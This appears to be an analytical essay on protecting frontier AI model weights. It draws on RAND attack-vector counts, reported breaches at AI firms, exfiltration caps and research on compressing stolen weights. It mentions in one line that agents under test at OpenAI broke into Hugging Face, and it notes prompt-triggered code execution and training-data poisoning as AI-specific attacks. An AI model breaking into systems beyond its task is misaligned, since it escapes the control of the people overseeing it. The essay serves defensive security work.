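
The work on interfaces is AI-specific, and confidential computing arguably is too, since developers have to make it work for models. Counting both, two of the eight (25%) are AI-specific, compared with 8% of all measures in the wider count.

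RAND also gave three examples of longer-term work to defend against the most capable attackers: physical limits on the flow of data out of systems that hold weights, special hardware that guards the weights while the model runs, and completely isolated networks for training and research. On the wider count, the first two are AI-specific.

Eight priorities and three examples are too few to give a reliable percentage, but they suggest that AI-specific work is a larger share of what developers had left to do than of everything they need to do. That would fit the experts' belief that many organisations already had many of the ordinary measures in place.

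### A second list of attacks

In RAND's later study of algorithmic insights, the know-how for building models, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same nine categories and found 44 vectors. They labelled five of these (11%) AI-specific, close to the 13% in the 2024 study.

The rest of the list changed much more. In the next table, the "digital" group combines the first four categories from the 2024 list. The "physical, human and surveillance" group combines physical access, human intelligence and nontrivial access to data or networks.

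| Group | Weights, 2024 | Know-how, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital intrusion | 15 (39%) | 10 (23%) |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 (13%) | 5 (11%) |
| Physical, human and surveillance | 15 (39%) | 25 (57%) |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 (8%) | 4 (9%) |
| **Total** | **38** | **44** |

Watching or talking to people offers many more ways to steal know-how than to steal weights. The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found that some attacks, such as social engineering and the use of exposed passwords, were feasible even for amateurs, which they attributed mainly to mistakes by the defender's staff and weaknesses in its procedures.

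The AI-specific share held up partly by coincidence, because the five attacks in the category changed. Three of the original five remain: flaws in the ML stack, prompt-triggered code execution and extraction. The category lost distillation and tampering with the ML supply chain, and gained leaks through AI coding assistants and the poisoning of training data so that a model later gives away secrets.

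The 2026 count has one advantage for a question about staffing, because each of its vectors corresponds more closely to a distinct piece of defensive work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a five-part test for what counted as a vector. Among other things, an attack had to need different security measures from the others, and security professionals had to be able to tell it apart clearly.

However, the people consulted for the study may have been less likely to notice AI-specific attacks. Of the 20 workshop participants, the study lists only one with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. It lists eight in security engineering or security leadership, and three in human intelligence attacks. More than half of the experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 study had worked at frontier AI companies.

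The second list is also not independent of the first, because Sella Nevo and Henry Bradley worked on both studies and the second study took most of its vectors from the first. The second list is better evidence that the categories can be reused than that the true AI-specific share is a little over 10%.

### Why a small share can still matter

Percentages like these depend on how finely the attacks are divided. RAND says its categories are mainly there to make the list easier to read, and that some of them overlap. It lists seven vectors for physical access, with separate entries for an armed break-in and a military takeover, but only one for social engineering, which covers everything from mass phishing emails to a carefully planned deception of one executive. If RAND had counted physical access as one vector, the total would have been 32 and the AI-specific share 16%, with no change in the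 threat to the weights.

Attackers also use some vectors much more often than others. From 2015 to 2018, criminals used the SamSam ransomware to exploit flaws that had become public between 2010 and 2012, and reportedly made $5.9 million. Military takeovers of a developer are likely to be much rarer, but the two kinds of attack count equally towards the 38.

Successful attacks also differ in how much damage they do. A stolen password may give a thief access to only one employee's email, while a forgotten backup may give him the entire model. An imitation made by distillation may or may not be good enough for his purposes.

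For the defender, the biggest problem with counting is that an attacker may need only one open route. RAND notes that different kinds of attack can often provide independent paths to the weights, so extra spending on defending against one doesn't make up for neglecting another. A developer that has dealt with 37 of the 38 vectors (97%) can still lose the model through the remaining one.

A made-up example shows how a rare attack can come to matter more than all the common ones. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a developer's weights. Nine are common attacks, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given year. The tenth is an unusual attack with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail:

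1 − (0.9⁹ × 0.98) = 62%

If the developer closes only the unusual route, the risk falls to 61%, so hiring a specialist for that route would be a poor use of money. The developer should hire people who can close the common routes.

Now suppose it has done this so well that each common attack has only a 0.1% chance of success:

1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.98) = 2.9%

The unusual route is still only one of the ten, but it now accounts for more than two-thirds of the remaining risk, and closing it would reduce that risk to 0.9%. So the specialist, who was a poor hire before, may now be the best one available.

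The unusual route in the example could be extraction, which is specific to AI, but it could just as easily be a planted employee or a side-channel attack, which are not. The argument that rare attacks matter more once the basics are in place therefore supports the state-grade view as much as the AI-specific one. Of the attacks on RAND's list that only states can carry out, more are traditional espionage than AI-specific.

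The routes are also not fully independent, because real attackers usually combine several of them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. A thief might phish an employee, use the stolen password to get into the network, and then exploit a flaw in the ML stack to reach the weights. Good conventional security can prevent this AI-specific attack by stopping the thief at either of the first two steps, even if nobody at the company knows about the flaw.

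That is less true of extraction and distillation, which a paying customer can attempt without breaking into anything. Of the attacks on the list, these two are therefore most like the independent tenth route in the example.

We would need realistic probabilities, not invented ones, to know how much such routes matter in practice. Records of past thefts could help us estimate them, but those records leave out a lot. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

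## What real breaches at AI developers show

No developer of a leading AI model has publicly confirmed a theft of its weights. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025. The closest incident since then is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. The criminals reached a few customers' unfinished weights.

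People have taken many other things from AI developers, and two developers have lost control of weights they had chosen to share. The table lists the best-documented cases and, in the last column, the kind of work that would have prevented or caught each one.

| When | Whose | Way in | What got out | Weights? | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to December 2023 | Google | An engineer uploaded files to a personal cloud account | Designs for AI chips and data-centre software | No | Conventional |
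| 2023 | OpenAI | An outsider got into Slack, the staff messaging system; method not public | Details about GPT-4 | No, according to OpenAI | Conventional, as far as is known |
| March 2023 | Meta | Somebody posted files that Meta was sharing with approved researchers | The LLaMA models | Yes, leaked | Conventional |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A customer's employee posted a copy | A compressed version of an older model | Yes, leaked | Conventional, plus AI-specific work on tracing the copy |
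| July 2026 | OpenAI | Outside researchers broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts | Access to source code | OpenAI says the code store holds none | Conventional |
| September 2026 (alleged) | OpenAI | An engineer hid a recorder in a meeting room | Recordings of meetings | OpenAI has no indications of it | State-grade |
| By early October 2026 | Anthropic | Authorised testers used flaws in suppliers' business software | Salary data, meeting transcripts, Slack messages | No, according to Anthropic | Conventional |
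| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Stolen credentials, then a break-in at a cloud provider | Billing records, datasets, access keys | Yes, a few customers' unfinished weights | Conventional |

The table leaves out distillation and the July 2026 attack in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### A year of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the technology behind its AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. According to the March 2024 indictment, he avoided notice by pasting text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs, and uploading those.

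The files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and its custom network cards. According to the US Department of Justice's announcement *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a start-up in China about a month after the first upload. By early 2023 he was founding his own company there, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

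Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he had an intern use his Google badge several times while he was in China promoting his own company, so that he would seem to be at the office. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

Several ordinary controls could have stopped or caught him. Many banks block uploads from work laptops to personal cloud accounts. That may be harder for Google, whose staff have good reasons to use Google Cloud, but software that detects unusual copying could still have flagged a year of uploads to one personal account. Google could also have let fewer people see the files. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many of them were open to a large number of employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero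 de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). And if Ding ever logged in from China on a day when his badge opened a door in California, comparing the two logs would have shown that someone else was using his badge.

None of these controls requires any knowledge of AI. The case looks less like state espionage than it first did. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade-secret counts and sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In RAND's terms, he was an OC3 attacker, an insider with access but little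 money.

His method, pasting material into a notes app, would not have worked for model weights because the files are too large. Infobae, citing Reuters, reports that he took about 14,000 pages. Even at a generous megabyte per page, that is 14 gigabytes, less than 1% of a two-terabyte model.

In at least one other case of this kind, a grand jury indicted three engineers for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Prosecutors say the engineers moved confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran.

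### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room used for executive meetings and government briefings. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, planted it. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting conversations and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

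Lacsina, in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*, sets out the steps that prosecutors allege:

- Alfozan used a workplace search tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' schedules.
- From 24 September, someone using his wife's chatbot account asked how to build a recorder, listen to it remotely and encrypt its memory card.
- He planted the device on about 28 September. He had no permission to enter the room.
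- On 5 October, after security staff had found the device, a camera filmed him going into the room and looking behind the television.
- The same day, staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, along with his wallet and identity documents.
- Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

OpenAI found the first device during a security sweep, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. If the allegations are true, two conventional controls worked, the room search and the cameras, but two others failed. The badge lock should have kept out an engineer without permission, and there was little reason to let him look up where executives would be meeting. Prosecutors also say he used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

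The sweep seems to have caught only part of the recording. In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI throughout September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that he appears to have uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox. The device was in place for only two days, so if the filing is right, he must have recorded many of the conversations some other way, perhaps on a phone. Government buildings that handle secrets guard against this by making people leave their phones outside.

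It is unclear whether a foreign state was involved. In October, prosecutors told the court that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI project, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. But in November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage or acted as a foreign agent. The judge who granted him bail on 24 November said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

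Whoever was behind it, the case belongs under state-grade security, because few ordinary companies search their meeting rooms for microphones. Yet such an attack can be inexpensive and may not take much expertise. The recorder was built on a small, low-priced circuit board that anyone can buy, and the alleged spy seems to have needed a chatbot's help to set it up.

### What anyone at OpenAI could read

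The 2023 break-in at OpenAI was smaller in technical terms, as far as outsiders know. According to a Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express, an outsider took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That limits the damage in one sense, but it also means that details of the company's most important model were in channels every employee could read.

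Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that this was typical. The company kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI got into the repository with help from an Anthropic model.

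OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store does not contain the weights. Most of the evidence in the table is about documents. A company can be careless with its documents and still guard its weights well, because thousands of employees need to read documents but very few need a copy of the weights.

The long-standing remedy for the shared store is to let people see only what their job requires. This is hard at an AI developer because research depends on people seeing one another's work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep some of the open culture of academic research, partly to attract staff. Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI's researchers often modified the sandboxes in which they test new models, and that the changes were not always checked for security flaws. OpenAI says it now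 reviews its internal tools regularly. A good reviewer has to know which changes the research needs, so fixing even this ordinary problem takes some AI-specific work.

### Getting in through a supplier

Anthropic, like many companies, pays outside researchers who find flaws in its systems. Cathedral Systems, a security start-up a few months old, reported its findings to Anthropic through this programme in early October 2026. The Washington Post made them public at the end of the month.

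The fullest account is in Inc. Russia, which relays the Post's story. Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, according to Anthropic. It then turned to business programs Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration. Through these programs, Cathedral's AI agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed the company's most advanced models, all in less than 12 hours.

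Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It switched off the affected services until their makers had fixed the flaws, and found no sign that anyone else had exploited them. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

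Both companies had reasons to present the episode as they did. Cathedral sells security services, including to three federal agencies. Anthropic had filed for a public share sale only hours before the story appeared, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*. Alex Stamos, who runs security at the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic handles outside software, and said connecting such software to company systems is a problem across the industry.

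The testers got furthest through another company's ordinary business software. The controls that would have stopped them are standard at large companies: checking suppliers before connecting their products, giving each product access only to the data it needs, and keeping business systems separate from those that hold the models. According to Anthropic, this separation may be why the damage went no further. But the testers had to follow the programme's rules, and we don't know how far a thief with months to spare would have got.

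Attackers who broke into Fireworks AI reached model weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarises the company's bulletin of 9 November. In the first break-in, which Fireworks found on 6 October, the attackers stole internal credentials and used them to get at keys that a few customers had stored there. On 23 October, something went wrong at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day the attackers used the provider to get into those machines and run their own program. Fireworks detected them the same day, but by then they had reached billing information and, for a small number of customers, keys, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights.

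The attackers were a criminal gang after money, and they don't seem to have come for the weights. They wanted tokens they could resell, which let the holder use AI models at someone else's expense. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators at Google have seen victims incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. If thieves can come across weights while looking for something else, a developer can't assume that only people who want its model will try to reach it.

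Fireworks responded by replacing credentials, removing unnecessary permissions, separating parts of its network and improving its logs. These are all conventional security measures. According to Inc. Russia, the maker of the code editor Cursor said that an attacker had obtained a key it had given Fireworks, then used credentials found in the exposed data to publish a malicious extension. Such an attack could help someone reach an AI developer's weights, because malicious extensions run on programmers' computers.

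### Weights in other people's hands

Two earlier leaks are often cited as proof that weights get stolen. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. Within about a week, someone had posted the files for anyone to download. In January 2024 an unknown user posted a capable model on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's and said an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2.

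These cases differ from theft because Meta and Mistral had both decided to give the files to outsiders, and neither was guarding the model as a closely held secret. Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor a few months later. A developer that never gives out its weights does not face this risk, so the leaks are weak evidence of how easily a thief could take a model that only its developer holds.

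In all three cases, including Fireworks, the copy that got out or that attackers reached was held by researchers, a customer, or a hosting company rather than by its owner. There is no public case of anyone taking weights from the systems of the company that trained them. Three cases are not many, but they fit RAND's warning that a developer has much less control over its weights once they are on someone else's premises.

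The work this calls for is mostly conventional. Lawyers write contracts, security staff inspect the partner's systems, and someone decides whether the partner needs the files or could use the model through an API. The exception is the watermark, which requires people who understand models. They have to mark the weights so that a leaked copy can be traced to whoever held it, without making the model worse or letting the leaker remove the mark.

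It is debatable whether the Fireworks breach was the first confirmed theft of model weights. According to summaries of the company's bulletin, the attackers gained access to weights, which doesn't necessarily mean they copied them, though UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) puts the number of files they could reach in the tens of thousands. The weights were also unfinished. Fireworks lets customers train their own versions of models, and many of the models it works with have published weights, so a thief may have gained little that wasn't already free to download. The breach shows that weights at a hosting company can be as exposed as its invoices, but it isn't evidence that anyone can steal a frontier model.

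### Thefts that nobody reports

Seven of the eight cases in the table call for mainly conventional security work. That supports the view that protecting weights is mostly conventional security, but we only know about these cases because something made them public. The Ding and Alfozan cases went to court. Cathedral and Hacktron are security firms that gain from publicity. Whoever leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model posted them publicly, and Fireworks had to tell its customers what had happened to their data.

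If a state copied a developer's weights, the theft would probably not become public in any of these ways. The state would not publish the files or boast about it, and its officers would be beyond the reach of American courts. The theft might not involve any customer data. The original weights would still be on the developer's machines and work as before, so the developer might not notice. If it did, it would have reasons to keep quiet, especially while preparing to sell shares. OpenAI did not announce the 2023 break-in, which became public when the New York Times reported it in July 2024.

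Court cases also overrepresent clumsy thieves. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's finding that the evidence showed Ding's theft to be "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", although at sentencing he also called it systematic and brazen. Yet 19 months after his first upload, Ding still worked at Google and had the files in his personal account, so a more careful insider might never have been caught and included in the table.

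Companies' first statements also deserve some caution. When Fireworks issued its first notice on 9 October, it had found no sign that anyone had reached account or model data. A month later, after a second break-in, it listed weights among the data reached. OpenAI said it had no indications that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, but it said this in the week prosecutors announced his arrest, before they had described what was on his computer. The later filings don't contradict OpenAI's statement, but investigators were still working in late November.

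How much should the absence of a confirmed theft reassure us? It depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 30% chance that somebody has stolen a leading model's weights. If nine in ten such thefts became public, then hearing of none should cut our estimate to 4%. If only two in ten did, it should fall much less:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26%

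The numbers are invented, but the second case looks closer to the truth for state attackers, because RAND's national security experts said such operations rarely become public. The lack of public reports is stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen weights, because a gang would probably try to sell them or demand a ransom, and either would be hard to hide.

Criminals may also have little reason to steal weights. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, and a gang that wants a capable model can download an open one or steal someone's access, as the Fireworks attackers set out to do. A frontier developer's weights are most useful to a thief with data centres, engineers and a reason to keep the theft secret, which describes a state better than a gang. So if any thefts of weights are missing from the table, they are more likely than the listed cases to have required security strong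 enough to stop a state. Some may also have used AI-specific methods, such as extraction.

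## Keeping weights from leaving

A thief who has broken into a developer's network still has to get terabytes of weights out of it, while the answer to a customer's question takes up only a few kilobytes. A developer can therefore limit outbound data to a rate that is high enough for answers but too low to make stealing the weights practical. This might stop even a state that has beaten every other defence, or an employee who already has access to the network.

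RAND recommends that developers combine several measures: keeping few copies of the weights, giving staff only narrow channels to them, requiring more than one person to approve anything risky, and capping how much data can leave.

### Few copies and narrow channels

At SL2, the developer keeps weights on servers and off laptops. Researchers may still copy them between servers, so the security team has to block or look for copies that break the rules. At SL3, researchers can no longer make copies. The weights sit in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers, on machines that don't also run less secure workloads. The other measures depend on this centralization, because limiting traffic from one server doesn't protect the weights if a forgotten copy sits on another.

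SL3 also requires staff to use the weights through permitted interfaces, for which RAND describes three designs.

One design gives staff a short list of functions that the security team has checked. The function for serving customers takes in text and returns only the model's output. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions. One takes in the numbers that represent a text and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other takes in gradients (numbers showing how that output should change) and returns the matching gradients for the input. RAND thinks researchers could fine-tune a model this way without reading the weights.

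Checking these functions takes AI-specific knowledge, because a function can leak the weights without copying the file. One of RAND's examples is a function that returns the weight at a given position, which a thief can call for every position. A careful reviewer from any industry might catch that. The leak in RAND's other example is harder to spot. The function runs the model and scores the result with a formula the researcher chooses, which is a normal thing to want in research, but an engineer can choose formulas whose scores reveal the weights.

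Another design lets researchers run any code next to the weights but caps how much data comes back, for example at less than 1% of the weights' size per year. This suits research that nobody can plan in advance.

The last design is an isolated room. Researchers work freely with the weights on computers that have no network connection and no working ports, and guards keep phones and storage devices out. This relies on people being unable to carry much data out in their heads or on paper. Government agencies have long experience running such rooms, but the rooms are expensive and hard to scale up.

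RAND warned in 2024 that many existing research tools don't fit any of these designs because they give the user the weights directly. These tools included popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its answers. A developer that adopts permitted interfaces therefore has to rebuild some of its researchers' tools.

### How many people should have access

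The approval rules resemble those at a bank, where large payments often need two signatures. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and nobody can override the rule. Copying the full weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, requires approval from several people each time, including a senior executive. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the interface code takes effect. Otherwise a thief who controlled several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

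RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND's own limits for SL3 are 100 people for running code with capped output, 50 for using an isolated network, and 20 for making copies.

If each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of taking a bribe or losing control of their account, the chance that this happens to at least one of them in a year is about 2% with 20 people, 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. This supports the experts who wanted very few people to have access.

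But the answer changes if a theft needs two people. With 100 people, the chance that a thief compromises at least two in the same year is only about 0.5%, so a strict approval system can provide much of the protection of a shorter access list. These figures assume that each person's risk is independent, but a thief who sends the same convincing email to the whole research team may get several accounts at once.

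RAND also argues that better interfaces ease the trade-off, since a hundred people limited to a narrow interface may be less dangerous than twenty who can read the weights directly. Running the approval system is conventional security work, but deciding who needs direct access requires someone who understands the research.

### How long a theft takes

At SL4, RAND recommends capping how much data can leave through every connection to the machines holding the weights. Hardware should enforce the cap, for example through cables with limited capacity, because a thief who controls the machines could change a software setting. RAND suggests a total of about 5% of the weights' size per year, though it says more research is needed to choose the figure. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network by any route, and several people must approve each transfer.

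The time a thief needs depends on the size of the model, how far he can compress it, and how fast data can leave:

time to steal = size / (compression factor × permitted rate)

If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the machines holding them can send out one megabyte per second, stealing the weights without compression takes about 23 days, during which the security team could notice the theft.

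A thief has good reason to compress the file. Models usually store each weight in 16 bits but still work fairly well with four, so RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will take only four. That cuts the theft to six days. RAND adds that many models consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which are used for any given word, and that stealing a quarter of the weights might be enough to get dangerous abilities. It therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are when setting a cap.

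RAND's examples show how easily a cap can be too loose. RAND suggests that researchers might each get a gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. One researcher would need more than 160 years to take out a two-terabyte model, but all 50 accounts together could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is more than the size of the whole model when compressed to four bits per weight.

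### How far a thief can compress the weights

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that a thief can compress a model to well under four bits per parameter. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, so the compressed model has to give good answers quickly every time someone uses it. A thief only needs the compressed copy to hold enough information to rebuild the model later on his own machines, even if the copy can't run while compressed. He can unpack it slowly and then train it a little more to repair the damage from compression. He pays for this once, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch.

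The method splits each layer's weights into small groups, finds groups that resemble one another, and builds a codebook of typical groups. It then replaces each group with the number of the closest codebook entry. It applies the same process to the difference between the real weights and the codebook version, up to four times, to capture finer detail. To rebuild the model, the thief looks up the entries, adds them together, and fine-tunes the result.

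The main test used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. Brown and colleagues compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired it by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what its developer had used. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the repaired model scored 54.9%, compared with 56.5% for the original. A leading compression method designed for running models efficiently scored 23.5% at the same size, which is no better than guessing. Random weights given the same training also scored about as well as guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

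Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. At 16-fold, the theft would take about 35 hours instead of 23 days. The table shows other cases for the same two-terabyte model, assuming it stores 16 bits per weight.

| Bits per weight | Compression | Data to move | Time at 1 MB per second | Time at RAND's 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
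| 16 (no compression) | 1× | 2 TB | 23 days | 20 years |
| 4 (RAND's assumption) | 4× | 500 GB | 6 days | 5 years |
| 1.15 (little loss on the exam) | 14× | 140 GB | 40 hours | 17 months |
| 0.58 (clear loss on the exam) | 28× | 70 GB | 20 hours | 9 months |
| 0.1 (abilities not tested) | 160× | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 46 days |

The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. At 0.58 bits, the small model's exam score fell to 48.4%. The 160-fold figure comes from Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta. Brown and colleagues found that its compressed weights differed little from the originals, but they lacked the computing resources to test the rebuilt model's abilities. A model whose weights are close to the originals on average may still perform badly.

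It is also unclear how well the method works on large models. In one family of open models, the larger models' weights lost less accuracy, which suggests that a frontier model might compress even further. But in a test by Brown and colleagues, a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2 fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on an exam at about 1.5 bits per weight. That model got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison isn't fair. A multiple-choice exam may also miss damage to performance on longer tasks, such as writing software, which are a large part of why a current frontier model is worth stealing.

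Even so, a developer can't safely base its cap on the file's size. If it follows RAND's advice to assume a model ten times smaller, every time in the last column becomes ten times longer. The theft at 1.15 bits would then take 14 years, and even the untested 160-fold case would take 15 months.

### Hiding the weights in ordinary answers

Brown and colleagues also modelled a complete theft from a public service. Their thief controls the server but can't simply send out a file, because the defender checks that all outgoing data looks like normal answers. So he opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers they receive. The time this takes, in days, is:

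T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a chance p of noticing the thief on any given day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion weights, 200,000 fake accounts, hidden data making up 10% of each answer, and a 0.1% daily chance of detection. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, stealing the uncompressed model would take 6,000 days and almost always fail. With 32-fold compression, it would take about six months and succeed 83% of the time.

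If each user also receives one picture a day, stealing the uncompressed model takes 118 days and stealing the compressed model takes less than four. Adding pictures speeds up the theft more than compressing the model does, because a picture carries about 50 times as much data as ten pages of text.

The results depend heavily on the detection rate, which is largely a guess. If the defender had a 5% chance of noticing the theft each day, the uncompressed theft with pictures would almost certainly fail, but the compressed one would still succeed about 83% of the time. The model also leaves out the chance that moving more data makes a thief easier to notice, and that compressing the weights on the developer's own machines gives him away.

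### Defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of changing the weights themselves to make theft harder or easier to trace.

They first trained a model to be harder to compress by penalising patterns its weights shared. This increased the resources needed for compression by only 3% to 10%, so a thief who needed 40 hours would need at most about 44.

They also tested an idea that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023: keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. Some parts of a language model depend only on the product of two tables of weights, A and B. The defender can multiply A by a table R and B by its inverse, because the product stays the same:

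(A × R) × (R⁻¹ × B) = A × B

If the defender changes R every few minutes, pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. But the thief can work out the product, which never changes, and use it to put the pieces into a standard form. Brown and colleagues quickly recovered a useful version of one layer this way. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, but they still concluded that changing R isn't enough by itself.

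The most promising result was a watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was made. Adding it to a layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Brown and colleagues did not test it against deliberate removal. Their own method for repairing a stolen model uses a billion tokens, far more than the watermark was tested on. Because the watermark is made of small changes to the weights, it may not survive heavy compression either.

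All three defences are specific to AI, and none is ready to replace a cap on outgoing data. Brown and colleagues themselves describe such caps as one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

### Who can choose the right limit

An experienced network engineer from any industry can limit a connection's speed and set up a firewall and alerts for unusual traffic. Choosing the speed limit is harder, because it has to be low enough to stop a thief without stopping the company's work.

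Customer traffic is the largest obstacle. On Brown and colleagues' assumptions, 100 million users would receive three terabytes of text a day, more than the size of a two-terabyte model. RAND's annual cap of 5% of the model's size would allow only 100 gigabytes, enough for about 9,000 of those users. A developer could serve more people by compressing the text, as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested in 2024, or by dividing its service among many separate groups of machines with a cap on each. It could also send out pictures and video from different machines, so that only text has to leave those holding the language model's weights. Judging which of these would work requires knowing how the service runs.

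Training causes a different problem. A training run regularly saves checkpoints, which can be larger than the finished weights because they include extra data for resuming the run. If the checkpoints are stored outside the protected area, every save looks like a theft, and a strict cap on outgoing data would block it. The engineers therefore have to include the storage in the protected area.

Researchers may need more data than a security team would guess. If a model had 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, a full record of its internal activity would take up two megabytes per token. A monthly allowance of one gigabyte would cover only 500 tokens, about a page of text. Researchers would have to do most of the analysis on the system that holds the weights and take out only the results. RAND expected that developers might need new tools for this.

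Finally, somebody has to keep checking how small a thief could make the model by trying to compress it and repair the damage, which takes people who know how to train models. RAND's SL4 also calls for attempts to smuggle data out, both by hand and with software that constantly tries to reach the internet. Professional penetration testers can run those tests, but they would need help working out how little data a thief would have to move to steal the model.

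This helps explain what RAND calls a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some thought the limits extremely useful and feasible without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The optimists have the better case for research machines, where the results that need to leave are often small. The sceptics have a stronger case for a public service with millions of users, and the compression results give them another argument against any limit based on file size.

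### What developers say they do

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls, many of which followed established practice at other security-conscious organisations. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access soon expires. Company computers run only approved software.

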